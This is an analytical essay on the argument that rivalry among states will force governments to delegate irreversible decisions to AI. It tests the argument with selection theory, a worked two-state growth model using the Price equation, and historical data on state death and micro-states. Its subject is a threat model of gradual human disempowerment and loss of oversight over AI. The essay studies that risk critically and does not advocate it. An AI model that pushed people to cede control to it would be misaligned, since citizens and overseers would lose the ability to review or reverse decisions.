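# Elimination and differential influence as mechanisms of selection among states

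## The argument that rivalry forces states to hand control to AI

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) for a widening range of work, and in most of it an official can still check what the system produced and overrule it. Some writers on AI risk expect that to change, in large part because of competition between states. Their claim, the competitive-displacement argument, is that states that keep humans in control will fall behind and give way to rivals that delegate control to AI, so every state comes under pressure to delegate.

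A state delegates, in this sense, when it gives AI systems decisions that humans can no longer effectively review or reverse. A finance ministry has delegated if a model sets tax rates in a way no official can follow or undo, but not if it only asks the model for a revenue forecast.

People who worry about states handing control to AI worry mostly about what would happen to citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that states have served their populations partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less, and a government that drew its income and security from AI might need them less still. An electorate that foresaw this could vote to keep humans in charge, but according to the competitive-displacement argument, its state would then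 suffer in competition with its rivals. How much of the argument one should believe depends greatly on how badly the state would suffer and whether it would cease to exist.

### The premises

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A state that delegates gains an advantage over a state that keeps humans in control.
2. Advantages of this kind decide how states fare against one another.
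3. States that fare badly disappear or change their ways.
4. Delegation therefore spreads, until no state of any weight keeps humans in control.

Premise 1 is a forecast about AI. Kulveit and colleagues defend it first for companies. They expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions about investment and supply chains, putting firms with strict human oversight at a disadvantage, perhaps until they can no longer compete. For states, they mention defence, economic planning, regulation and diplomacy. The premise holds only if oversight itself is a disadvantage. Otherwise a cautious state could buy the same systems as its rivals, leave its officials in charge of them and be no worse off. Kulveit and colleagues think oversight will be a disadvantage because they expect AI labour to be too fast, and too large and complex in scale, for humans to supervise. Past technologies offer little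 help in judging that claim, but much more in judging premises 2 and 3, which concern how states compete and would apply to any advantage.

The paper also lists reasons for delegating other than rivalry. AI administrators may cost less than human ones in the long run. They take no bribes and build no power bases, at least while someone controls them, which appeals to rulers who distrust their own officials. Both reasons would apply even to a government with no rivals. Refuting the competitive-displacement argument would therefore rule out only one of the pressures towards delegation.

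### What happens to a state that refuses

Proponents of the argument describe the penalty for refusing to hand control to AI in different ways. Kulveit and colleagues write in their summary that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". That sentence covers decision-makers of every kind, in markets and culture as well as government. Their claims about states in particular are milder. States will adopt AI to maintain their "relative power", and a country that relies on humans might find itself at a significant disadvantage in international relations. When they discuss remedies, they imagine some countries giving up the economic benefits of AI to stay aligned with human values. Those countries survive, but the most powerful economies are then in the countries whose populations have lost the most control. One can accept this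 last scenario and still doubt that any state would be displaced in the ordinary sense.

Allan Dafoe came to the subject through technological determinism, a family of views on which technology drives social change more than human choices do. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2015 paper in which Dafoe argued that economic and military competition constrains large-scale outcomes, even if everyone can make uncompetitive choices locally for a while. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe, who by then directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, said that technology only opens a door, and military and economic competition "forces us through". He argued that once one group uses a technology to gain an advantage, the others must either adopt it or end up "losing their resources to the new, more fit group".

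Dafoe thinks of this as a series of filters. What people build in a given town or workshop depends on their own ideas. To last and spread, their way of living needs resources, which exposes it to economic competition, and over a long enough period it usually faces a hostile neighbour too. His main case is Japan, which kept its distance from Western technology until American warships arrived in 1853. But a country can lose resources in very different ways. A conquered country loses them to the victor, while a country whose exporters lose their customers also loses resources but keeps its borders, government and army.

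Dan Hendrycks's 2023 argument, which Kulveit and colleagues discuss among earlier work, relies explicitly on natural selection. Hendrycks argues that evolutionary pressure favours selfish species and that future AIs will probably be among them. Selection of this kind does not require genes, only variants that differ, persist in recognisable form and spread at different rates. In his account, countries and companies that resist automation lose out to those that accept it, which expand their influence. The Darwinian vocabulary is close to literal for AI systems, since a company can delete one model and run thousands of copies of another. It is harder to apply to states, because there are only about two hundred of them, they rarely die, and they do not breed. Selection among states therefore has to work through something other than death and reproduction.

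### From firms to states

Economists faced this difficulty before political scientists did. By the mid-twentieth century they had considerable evidence that managers did not calculate how to maximise profit in the way textbooks assumed. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed dropping that assumption. He treated the economy as an "adoptive mechanism" that selects among firms' actions by realised profit, whatever the reasons behind them. He wrote that firms with positive profits survive and "those who suffer losses disappear", a passage that Blume and Easley (2007) used as the epigraph to *Market Competition and Selection*. Alchian's contemporary Stephen Enke compared surviving firms to houseflies that live through a cold night because they are in a warm house, though they are no cleverer than the flies dying outdoors.

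Kenneth Waltz applied the same reasoning to world politics in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of neorealism, which explains states' behavior by the pressures of a system with no government above them. Waltz did not cite Alchian or Enke, but Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, traces the theory back to them. In Waltz's version, states that conform to successful practice rise and the rest "fall by the wayside". Good practices come to prevail both because competition weeds out the unfit and because states imitate whoever is doing well, through "socialization". Waltz held that the theory did not need to assume rationality, as John Mearsheimer notes in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009).

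Falling by the wayside is much vaguer than going bankrupt, which is what closes Alchian's loss-making firm. The economist Edith Penrose objected to the mechanism even for firms. She observed in 1952 that nothing guarantees a constant supply of more firms than the market can support, so competition may never be fierce enough to leave only the best. The objection is stronger against Waltz, because states die much less often than firms. Waltz answered that large firms in a concentrated industry seldom fail either, and "their fortunes nevertheless rise and fall". Rendall thinks this is a good reply but thinks it changes the theory, because if what counts is rising to the top and staying there, fitness no longer means the propensity to survive.

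Rendall therefore defines a state's fitness as its expected influence over international relations, because modern states as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea survive easily, but remaining a great power is hard. Under this definition, selection can occur even if no state is eliminated. A practice becomes more influential when the states that follow it grow larger, just as Walmart shapes retailing although corner shops outnumber it. It also becomes more influential when other states copy it. Rendall calls the copiers a state's "students" and thinks they matter more than its "babies", the colonies it founds. Sweden left the great-power contest after the seventeenth century and had some three hundred fairly quiet years. Prussia stayed in, rose to dominate the continent, and ended in two failed bids for hegemony and the partition of Germany. Sweden was more secure, but Prussia had more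 influence for most of that time.

This is probably the best foundation for a competitive-displacement argument that does not rely on conquest. But by Rendall's logic, democracies should have lost ground in the Cold War, because their voters care more about security than about influence and the Soviet Union competed harder. They did not lose ground, because they started out richer and more productive. Rendall compares them to worker-managed firms, which depart from profit maximisation but still last for decades beside conventional competitors. Human control might similarly slow a government down but bring compensating benefits, such as citizens who trust the state and pay their taxes willingly. Premise 1 holds only if delegation still gives states an advantage after counting those benefits, so showing that machines decide faster is not enough to establish it.

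### Three fates

A state that refuses to delegate could face any of three outcomes, which the literature tends not to distinguish when it uses words like "displaced" and "outcompeted".

A state may be eliminated, meaning that it stops existing as an independent member of the system. Conquest is the classic cause, but a state can also break up from within or merge into a neighbour.

A state that refuses to hand control to AI may later give up its refusal, in which case it survives with its borders intact but humans no longer control it. Its leaders may copy a rival that seems to be succeeding, which is emulation. Or a stronger state may get them to change course by offering aid, market access or membership of an organisation, or by threatening sanctions, which is inducement. A threat of force also counts as inducement if the government yields before anyone carries it out.

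A state that refuses to delegate to AI may also survive but lose influence relative to states that delegate, which is differential influence. If five of ten equally large states delegate and grow faster, all ten could still exist some decades later. The five states still governed by humans would cast half the votes in any assembly with one vote per country, but they might produce only a tenth of the world's output. Whether the shift ever goes that far depends on how large the gap in growth is and how long it lasts.

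The distinction matters to a government deciding whether to hand control to AI. If a state is eliminated because it refused, its sacrifice achieves nothing, since human control disappears anyway. But if refusing only reduces its share of world output, its people still run their own affairs. They may not think this is worth the sacrifice if decisions made elsewhere strongly affect their lives, through the prices they pay or the technical standards they must accept. Different electorates could reasonably disagree about whether it is.

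### Selection and incentive

The word "forces" in the usual statement of the argument is also ambiguous, because competition can act through selection or through incentive. Selection can change the make-up of a population without changing anyone's mind. Enke's flies, for example, did not move indoors out of fear of the cold. Similarly, if states with humans in control shrank or vanished while states that delegate to AI grew, delegation would prevail whatever leaders intended, even if no government ever changed its policy. Incentive works through what leaders fear or want. A president might read that a rival has automated its procurement or air defences, worry about falling behind, and order the same.

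Kulveit and colleagues write about states mostly in terms of incentives: states "face a growing pressure", see strategic advantages and respond to them. Hendrycks relies much more on selection. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe tries to join the two using vicarious selection, an idea from the history of aviation. Engineers test wings in a wind tunnel so that bad designs fail there instead of in a crash. Similarly, leaders can picture the defeat that a policy would bring and drop the policy beforehand. On this view, wars can be rare and still govern behaviour, because everybody anticipates them.

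However, a model is useful only if it resembles the conditions it is meant to represent. Leaders who adopt a technology because they fear conquest, when conquest is not in prospect, are acting on a belief that better information or a different government could change. Selection does not depend on beliefs. Selection and incentives also support different predictions. Alchian warned, in a passage quoted by Rendall, that to read his theory as one of individual behaviour "is fatal", because it predicts which types of firm will come to dominate but not what any particular firm will do. The same limit applies to states. Selection alone implies that states which delegate control to AI will gain influence in the world, but not that rivalry will push France or India to delegate. The claim that rivalry pushes *all* states to do so also requires an argument about incentives.

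Rendall notes that selection cannot operate unless states keep their characteristics long enough to benefit or suffer from them, and he looks for that continuity in institutions and strategic culture. A policy of keeping officials in charge of AI might not last long enough, since a new cabinet could drop it in a month. Delegation is much harder to undo, because the definition used here includes decisions that humans can no longer reverse. This difference would help delegation spread even if competitive pressure were weak or intermittent, since a state that resisted for thirty years and gave in during one crisis could not easily go back.

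### If conquest is impossible

Nuclear weapons may have removed the harshest penalty, conquest, for the states that matter most. A state has a second-strike force when enough of its nuclear weapons would survive any first attack to inflict unbearable damage in return. States usually rely on submarines at sea, along with missiles on mobile launchers or in hardened silos. The force must threaten more damage than any territory is worth, even to an attacker that is richer and better armed in every other respect, but it need not match the attacker's in size or be able to win a war. Nuclear protection here means this safety from conquest, which lasts only as long as an enemy cannot find and destroy the weapons first or shoot down what remains. It does not protect a country's export markets or alliances, or keep a failing government from collapsing. Given Russia's large deterrent, for example, Rendall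 finds it hard to see how NATO or the European Union threatened Russian survival before the invasion of Ukraine, but he has no doubt that Western actions threatened Russian influence.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe for 80,000 Hours, asked whether Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, really adopts technologies because it would otherwise face invasion. Dafoe conceded that military competition has declined a great deal, but gave two reasons for thinking that the pressure persists. First, claims about losing ground to an adversary still carry force in domestic politics, in Britain as elsewhere. Second, Britain once kept a patchwork of local power stations, which suited its taste for local self-government, but moved to a national grid when the costs became excessive around the Second World War. The political incentive could exist even if the danger were imaginary. The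 grid example comes from a time when Britain had no nuclear weapons and had good reason to fear invasion, so it cannot show what a protected state would do.

If no great power can conquer another, Premise 1 mostly stands, though some of the military advantage from delegation loses its value if it can never be turned into victory. Premise 2 holds in a weaker form, in which advantage determines how much influence states have but no longer whether they exist. Premise 3 is weakened most, because states that fare badly no longer disappear unless they collapse from within. The conclusion then requires that these states either change or shrink until their refusal makes little difference to the world, and selection alone guarantees neither. A protected state may be able to refuse for a very long time. Whether it does depends on how much falling behind harms its rulers and its people, and on whether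 the leading states' advantage keeps growing or levels off.

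## A worked model of two states that cannot conquer each other

In this model, two states, A and B, start with equal economies and have enough nuclear submarines that neither could attack the other and survive. A delegates much of its government to AI, and its economy grows at 5% a year. B keeps officials in charge of most decisions and grows at 2%. These rates are invented, and nobody knows whether delegation would produce so large a gap, but we can use them to work out what such a gap would do if conquest were impossible.

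Let influence mean economic output for now, and let s be A's share of the two states' combined output. The share changes according to the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use for populations in which competing types grow at different rates:

ds/dt = s(1 − s)(gA − gB)

Here gA and gB are the two growth rates. The product s(1 − s) is largest when the states are equal and shrinks towards zero as either state's share approaches 100%, so A gains about 0.7 percentage points in the first year but only about 0.14 a year once its share reaches 95%.

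The ratio of A's output to B's is easier to follow than the share. It rises by a factor of 1.05/1.02 each year, or about 1.029, and so doubles roughly every 24 years. After 25 years the shares are about 67% and 33%. They are 81% and 19% after 50 years, and 95% and 5% after a century. (The equation assumes continuous growth, so the rates to put into it are the logarithms of 1.05 and 1.02, which differ by 0.029 rather than 0.03.)

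After a century, both states still exist, and B's economy is about seven times its original size. B's share is tiny only because A's economy has grown more than 130-fold.

The result depends heavily on how large the gap is and how long it lasts. If A grew at 2.5% instead of 5%, it would have only 53% of output after 25 years and 62% after a century. If the gap closed after 25 years, the shares would stay at 67% and 33% indefinitely. Suppose instead that delegation made A's economy 30% more productive once and had no further effect on growth. A's share would rise to about 57% and stop there. A competitive-displacement argument that relies on influence therefore needs delegation to raise the growth rate for decades, which is a much stronger claim than that it makes governments more efficient. (If AI made growth itself accelerate, the shares would move faster than in any of these cases.)

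### Two ways for the average to change

We now add delegation to the model. Let z be the fraction of its important decisions that a government has delegated. A has z = 0.8 and B has z = 0.2. The two states start equally large, so the average of z weighted by influence starts at 0.50.

The population geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that splits any change in such an average into two parts. Weighted by influence, it reads:

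change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Each state's growth factor, w, is its influence at the end of the period divided by its influence at the start, and w̄ is the average of these factors. Δz is the change in a state's level of delegation. The averages and the covariance weight each state by its starting share of influence. The covariance term, or selection term, is positive when states that delegate more also grow more. The within-state term is positive when individual states come to delegate more.

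Over 25 years, A's output multiplies by 3.39 and B's by 1.64, so w̄ is about 2.51. The covariance is 0.26, and dividing it by w̄ gives 0.10. Average delegation therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.60, although neither government has changed how it works.

Suppose that B responds to A's growth by raising its own delegation to 0.5 at the end of the period. The within-state term is half of B's growth factor, 1.64, times its increase in delegation, 0.3, divided by the mean growth factor, 2.51. This adds another 0.10 and brings the average to 0.70. If A could conquer B, B's growth factor would be zero and the average would be A's own level, 0.80. The entire rise of 0.30 would then come from the selection term, regardless of what A gained or lost in the war.

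| What happens over 25 years | Selection term | Within-state term | Average weighted by influence | Plain average over states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A outgrows B | +0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| A outgrows B, and B copies A halfway | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| A outgrows B, and B copies A completely | +0.10 | +0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A conquers B | +0.30 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Elimination is the case w = 0, and slow growth is a w somewhat below average on the same scale. Nuclear protection rules out w = 0, at least where conquest is the cause, and leaves the rest of the scale unchanged. In the table, complete copying and conquest both give an average of 0.80, so they leave the world equally delegated. But after copying, B still has a flag, an army and a government that made the decision itself.

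### What "delegation wins" could mean

The plain average counts each state once, whatever its size, so it stays at 0.50 as long as B survives and does not copy A, even if A comes to hold 95% of the world's output. Whether delegation wins may therefore depend on which average is used.

Which average matters depends on the question. For world prices, technical standards or the direction of AI research, the weighted average is probably the better guide, because large economies influence them most. The plain average is better for votes in an assembly where each country has one vote. Counting the people whose governments still answer to them requires weighting by population instead. If A and B had equal and stable populations, half of humanity would still live under a mostly human government, in a state that had been falling behind for a hundred years.

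The conclusion of the competitive-displacement argument is that no state *of any weight* keeps humans in control. In the model, B still has a third of world output after 25 years, which is certainly some weight. Even after a century it has 5%, a little more than Germany's share of the actual world economy today. So growth alone takes a very long time to make the conclusion true, even with a gap of three percentage points a year.

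The weighted average can also mislead B's politicians. In the first row of the table, it rises from 0.50 to 0.60 although no government has newly adopted delegation. A minister who learned of the rise might conclude that governments everywhere were adopting delegation and that B should hurry.

### Wealth, allies, norms and institutions

Output is the easiest kind of influence to model, since A's w rises as A gets richer. Allies are harder. If a third country leaves B's alliance for A's, A gains influence, B loses it, and the selection term rises. The third country may go on governing itself as before. But if A's alliance ran on a shared automated command system, joining might require the new member to delegate too, and that part of the change would belong to the within-state term.

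Norms mostly work through the within-state term, because a norm spreads when other states change what they do. This makes the equation hard to combine with Rendall's definition of fitness, under which a state gains influence when others imitate it. If A's "students" raise A's w, and their own conversion also appears as Δz, the sum counts the same event twice. To avoid this, one has to count imitation either as influence for the state being copied or as change in the state that copies.

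International institutions can raise a state's influence and change other states' practices at the same time. Extra votes in a lending body raise A's influence directly. If the body then lends only to governments that automate their tax offices, it induces borrowers to change their practices. A could also use its votes to keep B's exporters out of important markets, which would lower B's growth factor without changing its borders.

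### How customs spread between groups

Anthropologists have studied the same processes in much smaller societies. Cultural group selection is the idea that customs spread because groups that have them do better than others. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and their co-authors have developed it over several decades, mainly to explain why humans cooperate with strangers. *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (Richerson, Baldini and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three ways customs spread. Groups with useful customs may grow, split into daughter groups and replace their neighbours. People may copy the customs of groups that are visibly doing well. They may also leave a badly run group for a better one.

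Replacement belongs to the selection term and copying to the within-state term. Migration contributes to both. It changes the groups' growth factors because one gains people and the other loses them. Richerson and colleagues add that the loss may push leaders of the shrinking group to adopt foreign customs. In the two-state world, B's best engineers might move to A, and B's government might then start delegating to win them back.

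The three routes work at very different speeds. The best-known estimate for replacement comes from a 1995 study by Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, who used records of warfare among clans in New Guinea. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* reports that about 10% of clans died out every 25 years. At the rates in these records, a custom that benefited its group would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups.

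Even when defeat destroyed a clan, most of its members survived, fled and joined other clans, as Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) explain in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*. The clan's end as a social unit is enough for selection on customs, provided the refugees adopt their hosts' ways. The same paper describes a faster case from southern Sudan. The bridewealth customs of the Nuer, a cattle-keeping people, supported larger tribes than those of the neighbouring Dinka, so the Nuer could field more men. They expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and absorbed many Dinka lineages.

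Neither case is a good guide to the pace of selection among states. Clans are very small, and Peter Turchin, who applies mathematical models to history, thinks the size of the unit explains most of the difference in pace. In *The New Guinea Puzzle*, he points out that New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, which could hardly have survived if whole language groups died as often as clans do. If deaths become rarer as groups get larger, 500 to 1,000 years is probably too short an estimate for modern states, even without accounting for nuclear weapons. That estimate covers only death and replacement, however, and the two-state model shows that influence can shift considerably within 50 years while both states survive.

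Copying can be much quicker. *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, by Boyd and Richerson, takes a model of imitation that yields the replicator equation within a single group and extends it to many groups in contact. In the extended model, customs that benefit the group can spread rapidly under plausible conditions, though the result includes no measured number of years. Much depends on whether outsiders can see what they ought to copy. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* contrasts a radio, whose antenna every neighbouring boat can see, with a good system of bookkeeping. The radio may spread by imitation, while the bookkeeping might spread only because the harbour gangs without it tend to fail.

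Institutions, like the bookkeeping, are hard to copy. *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene* (Richerson and Boyd, 2001) gives four reasons: they often clash with what a society already has, and they are complicated, hard to observe from outside and hard to try on a small scale. China began to replace aristocratic government with officials chosen on merit about 2,200 years ago and completed the change some 800 years later, but other countries adopted the practice widely only in modern times. Delegation to AI could be easy or hard to copy, because a rival can easily see that A has bought an AI system for its tax office, but much less easily whether anybody there still overrules it. B might copy the purchase and keep its officials in charge, or misread A's success and give up more control than A ever did.

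Richerson and Boyd still expect competition to prevail in the long run. They describe a "competitive ratchet" in which societies with more productive farming and more complex organisation outcompete the rest, whether economically, by force or "for the hearts and minds of people". All three forms usually operate together. Europeans overwhelmed native populations in many parts of the world between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. China, Japan and India kept or recovered their independence, but had to borrow a good deal of Western technology and organisation to do so. This borrowing is a large-scale example of the within-state term, but it happened under a threat of conquest that the two-state model leaves out. It therefore gives little idea of how much China or Japan would have borrowed had they been protected by a nuclear deterrent and merely poorer than the West.

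All three routes also use up the differences on which selection depends. If B copies A completely, the covariance between delegation and growth drops to zero, since no difference in delegation remains. Richerson and colleagues express the importance of such differences by rearranging the Price equation. A custom that costs individuals something but helps their group can spread if

group benefit / individual cost > (1 − F)/F

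where F is the fraction of all the variation in the custom that lies between groups. With F at 0.01 the benefit must be 99 times the cost, but at 0.5 it only has to exceed it. Using opinion surveys, they found values above 0.01 for beliefs and habits among nations, religions and small political groups, and above 0.6 for a few. A policy that one government sets for a whole country varies only between countries, so F is 1 and the hurdle disappears. The condition matters more for things like trust in officials or willingness to pay tax, which differ from person to person and which human control of government may help to sustain.

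### Reallocation and learning among firms

Economists can measure both parts of the Price equation for firms because they have records of thousands of them. They usually split an industry's productivity growth into reallocation, in which better firms take market share from worse ones, and change within firms, which become more productive themselves. Giovanni Dosi and co-authors did this in 2015 for manufacturing in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, and found that change within firms contributed more than reallocation.

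That result casts doubt on the view that selection explains most change among states. Reallocation comes second even among firms, and it should matter less among states, because customers can switch firms quickly while most taxpayers cannot easily leave their state. J. C. Sharman, one of several critics of the comparison, doubts that states resemble firms closely enough. But the obvious differences mostly make selection among states weaker.

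Firms do not change only by imitating each other, however. A factory may improve because its own engineers had a good idea, and it would then have improved even without competitors. The within-state term is a flawed measure of rivalry for the same reason. If B delegates for domestic reasons, such as saving money, the term has the same value as if B had copied A. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence of why the government acted, which comes from archives and interviews rather than growth rates.

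The sizes of the two parts also depend on the method of decomposition. When B copies A halfway, the Price equation splits the rise of 0.20 almost evenly. A common alternative, which uses the average of each state's opening and closing values as weights, assigns about 0.12 to change within states and 0.08 to reallocation. The total is the same, so small differences between published decompositions deserve little attention.

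The history of synthetic dyes shows both processes in sequence. Richerson and colleagues, drawing on work by Johann Peter Murmann, recount that the earliest firms were British. German firms then lobbied their provincial governments to pay for research chemists at universities, hired the chemists' students, and built the first industrial research laboratories. By 1900 they dominated the world market. British and American governments, universities and firms copied the German system on a large scale only after the Second World War, in which large research programmes had proved their worth. For around half a century, then, the German advantage was visible and shifted market share, but competitors did not adopt the whole research system. Such delays occur partly because much of a firm's know-how consists of habits and unwritten routines that a competitor cannot buy.

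### Where the model stops working

Two states are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to establish a cause. A might have grown because of oil or good universities, and the covariance between delegation and growth would be the same. The real world has about two hundred states, but perhaps only ten matter much to the outcome, so luck can have a large effect. Biologists call this drift, in which a trait becomes more or less common by chance. For example, if one great power that delegates started a foolish war, human control could look superior for a generation.

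A's growth advantage may also reverse. If A grew three points faster for 25 years and then B did so for the next 25, they would end level. Sudden losses matter just as much, because a decade of A's advantage raises its output relative to B's by only about a third. A single disaster that destroyed a quarter of A's output, such as a failure that spread through all its automated ministries, would wipe out ten years of gains. If human oversight is useful mainly in rare emergencies, it should look like a burden with no benefit in most years.

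There is also little reason to assume that selection is moving all states towards a single best form of government. Richerson and Boyd compare institutional change to a search over a landscape with many peaks, where a society that improves step by step can get stuck on a low one. They think ancient states changed their institutions for long periods without finding any that were decisively better. Small Greek city-states governed by their male citizens existed in the same era as bureaucracies in western Asia, until Philip and Alexander rebuilt the Greek state on Asian lines to conquer and run an empire. Delegation with strong courts and delegation under a dictator might be two different peaks, and the single number z would not distinguish between them.

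Treating influence as one number causes the most trouble. Bagg, in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, grants for the sake of argument that all social practices are adaptations and still doubts that this helps social scientists much. A biologist studying an animal can usually start from a few pressures, such as finding food and avoiding predators. A social practice faces so many pressures that it can be "adaptive" in too many ways. Suppose A has 81% of world output but only 40% of the world's allies, however one counts them. If output and allies count equally, A has about 60% of influence, and if output counts four times as much, A has about 73%. The model gives no basis for choosing between these weights. An analyst who picks them after seeing the outcome can make any practice look successful, so a fair test has to fix them beforehand.

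### Whether this counts as selection

Another objection is to the word "selection" itself. In the two-state model, no state is created or eliminated, and A only grows. On a strict view, calling this selection confuses the growth of an individual with the spread of a type, as if a child's growth from eating well were an example of natural selection.

Scholars of cultural evolution tend to use the word "selection" more loosely, though they disagree about how loosely. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich hold that selection can act on any pattern of heritable variation, and treat "natural selection" as a label for the combined result of many concrete successes and failures. The study of Maine lobstering requires only that groups differ and that their customs spread at different rates, so copying qualifies. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* counts a group's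 survival, growth and reproduction as natural selection, even when they depend on economic gain. It classes copying as cultural transmission, which it likens to contagion because a custom can spread without benefiting those who adopt it.

In *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, the economist Jason Collins asks why a custom copied from a successful group should spread within the new group unless it benefits the individuals who adopt it. If it does benefit them, their choices can explain its spread without group selection. The disagreement is far from settled, and *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review of the field, finds little consensus even on how human cooperation evolved.

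For states, it seems most useful to define selection by differences in how well they fare. A's growth then counts as selection, since delegation becomes more prevalent because the state that delegates fares better, and B's copying counts as emulation. Readers who want to reserve "selection" for births and deaths can call A's growth "differential growth" without changing any figure in the table.

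## State deaths since 1816 and the survival of micro-states

How much elimination has contributed to selection among real states depends on how often states have died and whether those that died had anything in common. Scholars of international relations long treated survival as the main goal of states without counting how many did not survive. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted them, first in an article and then in *State Death* (2007), a book covering two hundred years.

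Fazal defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. Annexation qualifies, and so can an occupation that leaves borders unchanged. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) therefore counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, although the United States did not want either country's land.

### How often states die

Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared every three years on average, when the world had about a third as many states as now. By Fazal's count, about a quarter of all states died violently in that period. *State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) finds that violent deaths virtually ceased after 1945. Most states that have disappeared since then merged with a neighbour, as in Germany and Yemen, or broke up, as Czechoslovakia did.

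J. C. Sharman, the critic of comparing states with firms, gives similar figures in *War, Selection, and Micro-States* (2015). Conquerors took 50 of 206 states, or 24%, which matches Fazal's quarter. Only 15 of those 50 disappeared for good, whereas Fazal writes that about half of the states that died violently later came back, which would leave about 25 gone for good. The two authors may have different rules for deciding when a new state is an old one restored.

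Sharman also puts the annual death rate at more than one in ten for firms and less than one in 1,000 for states. The rate for states depends on which deaths one includes. If the world had about 80 states on average over 190 years, 15 permanent deaths give a death rate of roughly one in 1,000 a year, 25 give one in 600, and all 50 conquests give one in 300. Fazal's figures for 1816 to 1945, which include peaceful deaths, give about one in 200. At that rate about half the states of 1816 would have disappeared by 1945, and Fazal finds that half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist.

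| Population | Deaths per year | Time for half to die at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | more than 1 in 10 | less than 7 years |
| States, 1816–1945, deaths of all kinds | about 1 in 200 | about 140 years |
| New Guinea clans | about 1 in 240 | about 165 years |
| States since 1816, all conquests | about 1 in 300 | about 210 years |
| States since 1816, permanent conquests | about 1 in 1,000 | about 700 years |

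The rate for clans comes from the records that Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used. States before 1945 died slightly faster than the clans did, which is surprising if death becomes rarer as groups get larger. But even that rate was far too slow for elimination to spread a new practice around the world within a few decades. The end of conquest therefore removed a slow form of selection. It may have had a much larger effect on incentives, because even rare wars can shape them.

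### Location and strength

However high the death rate, elimination favours strength only if the deaths fall mainly on weak states.

Fazal used event history analysis, which estimates how a state's risk of dying in a given year depends on its characteristics. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were most at risk. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer and gain strength and position from it. Neither can credibly promise to leave it alone, so both have a reason to move first. Korea, for example, lay between Japan, China and Russia, and Japan annexed it after fighting wars with the other two.

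The relationship between power and survival was "tenuous" once the analysis accounted for location. Neither military weakness nor a lack of allies was a good predictor of which states would die. In *When States Die*, Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012) proposed that territorial disputes, as well as geography, can lead to state death.

In *How States Die*, Lemke (2025) tested these ideas on a much larger population, including what Lemke calls territorial contenders, which control land without recognition from other states. Rebels who can keep a government out of part of its territory qualify, as does Somaliland, an example from Gleditsch's short note on the book. Strength was again unrelated to death, and victory in conflict was not associated with longer survival. The chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) confirms that buffers die more often, partly because they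 lose more wars, but finds no support for the argument about territorial disputes.

These results fit poorly with premise 2 of the competitive-displacement argument, that advantages decide how states fare. Elimination seems to have selected mostly for location, which no government can copy from a rival. A state that made itself stronger, by whatever means, would not have gained much protection.

The results do not show that strength is irrelevant, because it could help a state in any given war and still have little relationship with survival overall. Strong states take risks that weak ones avoid. Germany and Austria-Hungary were among the most powerful states in Europe in 1914, and neither was still an independent state in 1945. Weak states may also survive because a strong neighbour protects them. The data contain no case of a state with the kind of lead that some people expect AI to provide.

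### Learning without elimination

If state death is rare and has little to do with strength, Waltz's other mechanism, imitation, must account for most of the selection among states. Sharman doubts that it can, because learning from rivals is demanding. A government has to care how well its institutions perform and find out how its rivals' institutions work. It must then identify which feature made its rivals successful and rebuild its own institutions before circumstances change. Major wars are infrequent and victory has many causes, so even a diligent general staff can draw the wrong lesson.

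Managers of firms face the same difficulties, but a firm that keeps learning the wrong lessons eventually goes bankrupt. Sharman argues that learning must be backed by this kind of elimination. Without it, nothing removes the states that copied the wrong thing or did not copy at all.

A state's mistakes can be corrected without its death. Voters and army officers can remove leaders while the state survives, and lenders can force a government to change its budget. But these groups have their own aims. An electorate may punish a government for high prices and ignore the country's falling share of world output, so the changes it forces may differ from those that rivalry with other states would force.

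Sharman did fieldwork in three of the smallest states: Seychelles (a little over 100,000 people), St Kitts and Nevis (about 50,000) and Nauru (about 12,000). All three became independent after 1945 and remain so, even though the smallest states should have been the first to go if competition removed the weak.

Micro-states have faced coup attempts and secession votes. In 1981 mercenaries with South African backing flew into Seychelles disguised as a tourists' drinking club and fought a gun battle at the airport. They wanted to restore a former president, not to annex the islands. In 1998, 62% of voters on Nevis chose to secede from St Kitts, just short of the two-thirds majority they needed.

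Nauru's crisis was the most like a company's. The country grew rich on phosphate but lost most of the money, and by 2004 its creditors had put receivers in charge of its office tower in Melbourne. A company in that position would probably have closed, but Nauru, which has no army, kept its government and its seat at the United Nations. It earned money by hosting a detention centre for asylum seekers whom Australia did not want to admit.

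Rendall could accept all this, because a theory of influence does not depend on small states dying. Nobody would gain much by conquering Nauru, and few governments use it as a model. The survival of micro-states is strong evidence against the idea that weak states disappear, but it tells us little about what happens to a large state that falls behind.

### Why states look alike

Waltz's explanation for why states resemble one another so closely, competition, is hard to apply to micro-states because they face so little of it. Nauru has a constitution, a parliament, ministers and a national census, although no rival would punish it for lacking them.

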